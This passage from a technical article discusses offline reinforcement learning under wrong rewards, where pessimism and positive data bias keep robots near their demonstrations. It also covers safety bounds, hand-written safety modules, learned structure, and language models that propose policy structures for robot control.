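| Hopper, medium-replay: steps per episode | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
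| Half-cheetah, medium-expert: score | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

The reversed reward penalises the hopper for staying upright and moving forward. The policy trained with it on the medium data still did both, and it stayed upright longer than the policy trained with the true reward.

### Why the wrong rewards did so little harm

Part of the explanation is pessimism, a standard feature of offline reinforcement learning. The algorithm cannot test actions that are missing from the recordings, so it assumes they will turn out badly.

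Suppose it gives any such action a value of $-200$, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, and every recorded reward is $-1$. Staying within the recorded behaviour forever is then worth $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. Leaving it after $k$ steps is worth

$$
-100\,(1-\gamma^k) - 200\,\gamma^k = -100 - 100\,\gamma^k ,
$$

which is worse for every $k$. The policy therefore stays within the data, although the reward makes every step there unpleasant. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct".

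Staying within the data helps only if it leads to good behavior. The hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the long ones show good hopping. A policy that avoids running out of data has to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this property of a dataset a positive bias.

Behaviour cloning cannot exploit the bias in the same way because it copies one action at a time. If the recordings show a robot approaching a wall too fast to stop, with the crashes deleted, behaviour cloning will copy the approach because it appears in the data. A pessimistic algorithm works backwards from the point where each recording ends and learns to avoid the approach as well. In effect, it searches for a forward invariant set inside the data.

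Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given family, as long as the data has a positive bias for that family and covers everything the best policy would do. They also prove a safety bound. If $T$ is the step at which the robot first leaves the states in the data, the bound can be written as

$$
(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(T \le t)\ =\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]\ \le\ O(\iota),
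$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. If the data contains only safe states and some safe policy stays within it, they conclude, offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe".

That phrase overstates the bound. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and a robot leaves the safe data after exactly 500 steps in every episode, then $\gamma^{T} \approx 0.007$. At 50 steps a second, a bound of 1% would therefore allow a failure ten seconds into every run. A forward invariance proof rules out failure at any time, as long as its assumptions hold.

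### When the effect disappears

The half-cheetah data has no positive bias: all its recordings are equally long, so staying within the data doesn't favour good running. On the medium-expert data, training with the wrong rewards produced worse policies than behaviour cloning.

Varied data also weakens the effect, because it gives the robot many ways to stay within the recordings. Trained on the hopper's medium-replay data with the reversed reward, PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, still kept the robot safely upright for all 1,000 steps, but its task score was 31, compared with 101 with the true reward. Elsewhere, varied demonstrations are useful because they show a robot how to recover from errors. The two findings are compatible if the demonstrations show different ways to recover while pursuing the same goal.

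Too little pessimism is another cause of failure. In the example with the value of $-200$, suppose another path through the data earns a reward of 0 for 70 steps and then leaves. Its value is about $-99$, slightly better than staying forever at $-1$ per step, so the algorithm would choose to leave. Li and colleagues do not prove the survival property for CQL, which scored 81 on medium data from a two-legged walker with the true reward but no more than 15 with any wrong reward.

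The experiments also relied on knowledge of the task, even though the rewards were wrong. For the hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling. They used the true score to tune the pessimism for each dataset and reward, which an engineer without a correct reward could not do. In Meta-World, they marked successful recordings as finished. Without these marks, the data would generally have had no positive bias. With them, ATAC trained with the reversed reward inserted a peg in 92% of trials, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning.

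Li and colleagues tested safety more directly on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a simulated benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best specialised safe-learning algorithm on each dataset. On the four circling tasks, the costs of ATAC and PSPI were about 2.4 to 6 times the limit.

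The limit allows a total cost of about 34 per episode, so even a policy that meets it reaches only the weakest of the three safety levels. The results come from three random seeds and involve no real robots or camera images.

Relying on the data makes most sense when a supervisor reliably stops dangerous behaviour during collection, the remaining recordings mostly show the task done well, and the robot will work in similar conditions. But it can preserve bad habits. If every demonstrator reaches across a hot stove, changing the reward afterwards may not stop the robot from doing so, because the recordings contain no alternative.

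### Fixing only the safety-critical parts

Li compromises by learning only the reaching motion and writing the safety-related subtasks by hand. The choice of what to learn follows from the stability theorem, because the learned parts should satisfy the theorem's assumptions and stability should imply something useful, such as arrival at the goal.

Unlike test results, the proof for the fixed part still holds however often engineers retrain the learned part, provided the construction covers every weight setting. Engineers can therefore improve the robot's skill with a better dataset or a larger network without redoing the safety argument.

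A hand-written safety module works best when engineers can list the hazards, sensors can measure them and the relevant physics is well known, as with an arm moving among fixed pillars. It works less well when safety is part of the skill. How firmly a robot should hold a wet glass, for example, depends on friction and on the glass, so there may be no separate safety module to write. The engineer can still cap the force, but a cap low enough for the most fragile glass may be too low to hold a heavy one.

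### Learning the structure itself

When engineers know that a problem has structure but don't know what that structure is, the robot can learn it. Simão and Spaan's algorithms kept most of their data savings on the stock-trading problem even when they had to discover the dependencies, but not on the taxi task, where the relationships did not fit the assumed form well.

Euclideanizing flows also learn structure from data, in this case the hidden coordinates in which the motion is a straight line. The engineer requires only that the map to those coordinates be invertible. This is close to Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery and leave the content to learning, but it keeps a guarantee that holds for every map the robot could learn.

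Learning the structure is attractive when there is enough data to identify it and the engineer can express the required safety property as a condition on the whole class, as with invertibility. If safety instead depends on finding the right structure, the guarantee is only as reliable as the data.

### Letting a language model propose the structure

A language model can supply structure that would take an engineer a long time to write down. Zhu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (2026), uses a language model to turn ordinary instructions into a policy structure. This structure specifies which quantities matter for the task and how they depend on one another, and its numerical values are then learned from demonstrations.

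For a simulated lunar lander, for example, such a structure could make the sideways thrust depend on tilt and horizontal speed, and the algorithm would learn from the demonstrations how strongly. It would fit a handful of numbers instead of thousands of network weights. It would also ignore accidental patterns in the demonstrations, such as a pilot always landing from the left.

Zhu reports that a first version, called Knowledge Informed Models, learned efficiently and robustly on the simulated tasks Lunar Lander and Car Racing. In a second version, users revise the policy by adding instructions and demonstrations in turn. In a user study, people without technical training could produce dependable policies this way.

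The method suits tasks that are easy to describe but tedious to program, especially when demonstrations are scarce. But a plausible structure can be wrong. If the language model leaves wind out of the structure, no setting of the remaining parameters will make the lander respond to it, so more demonstrations won't help.

A structure that people can read is not necessarily safe. Revel accepts a new shield only after an automatic proof that the shield is safe. An engineer could require the same kind of proof for a language model's proposals and reject any for which it fails. The robot's safety would then not require a reliable language model, but it would require that the model of the robot and the list of hazards used in the proof be reliable.
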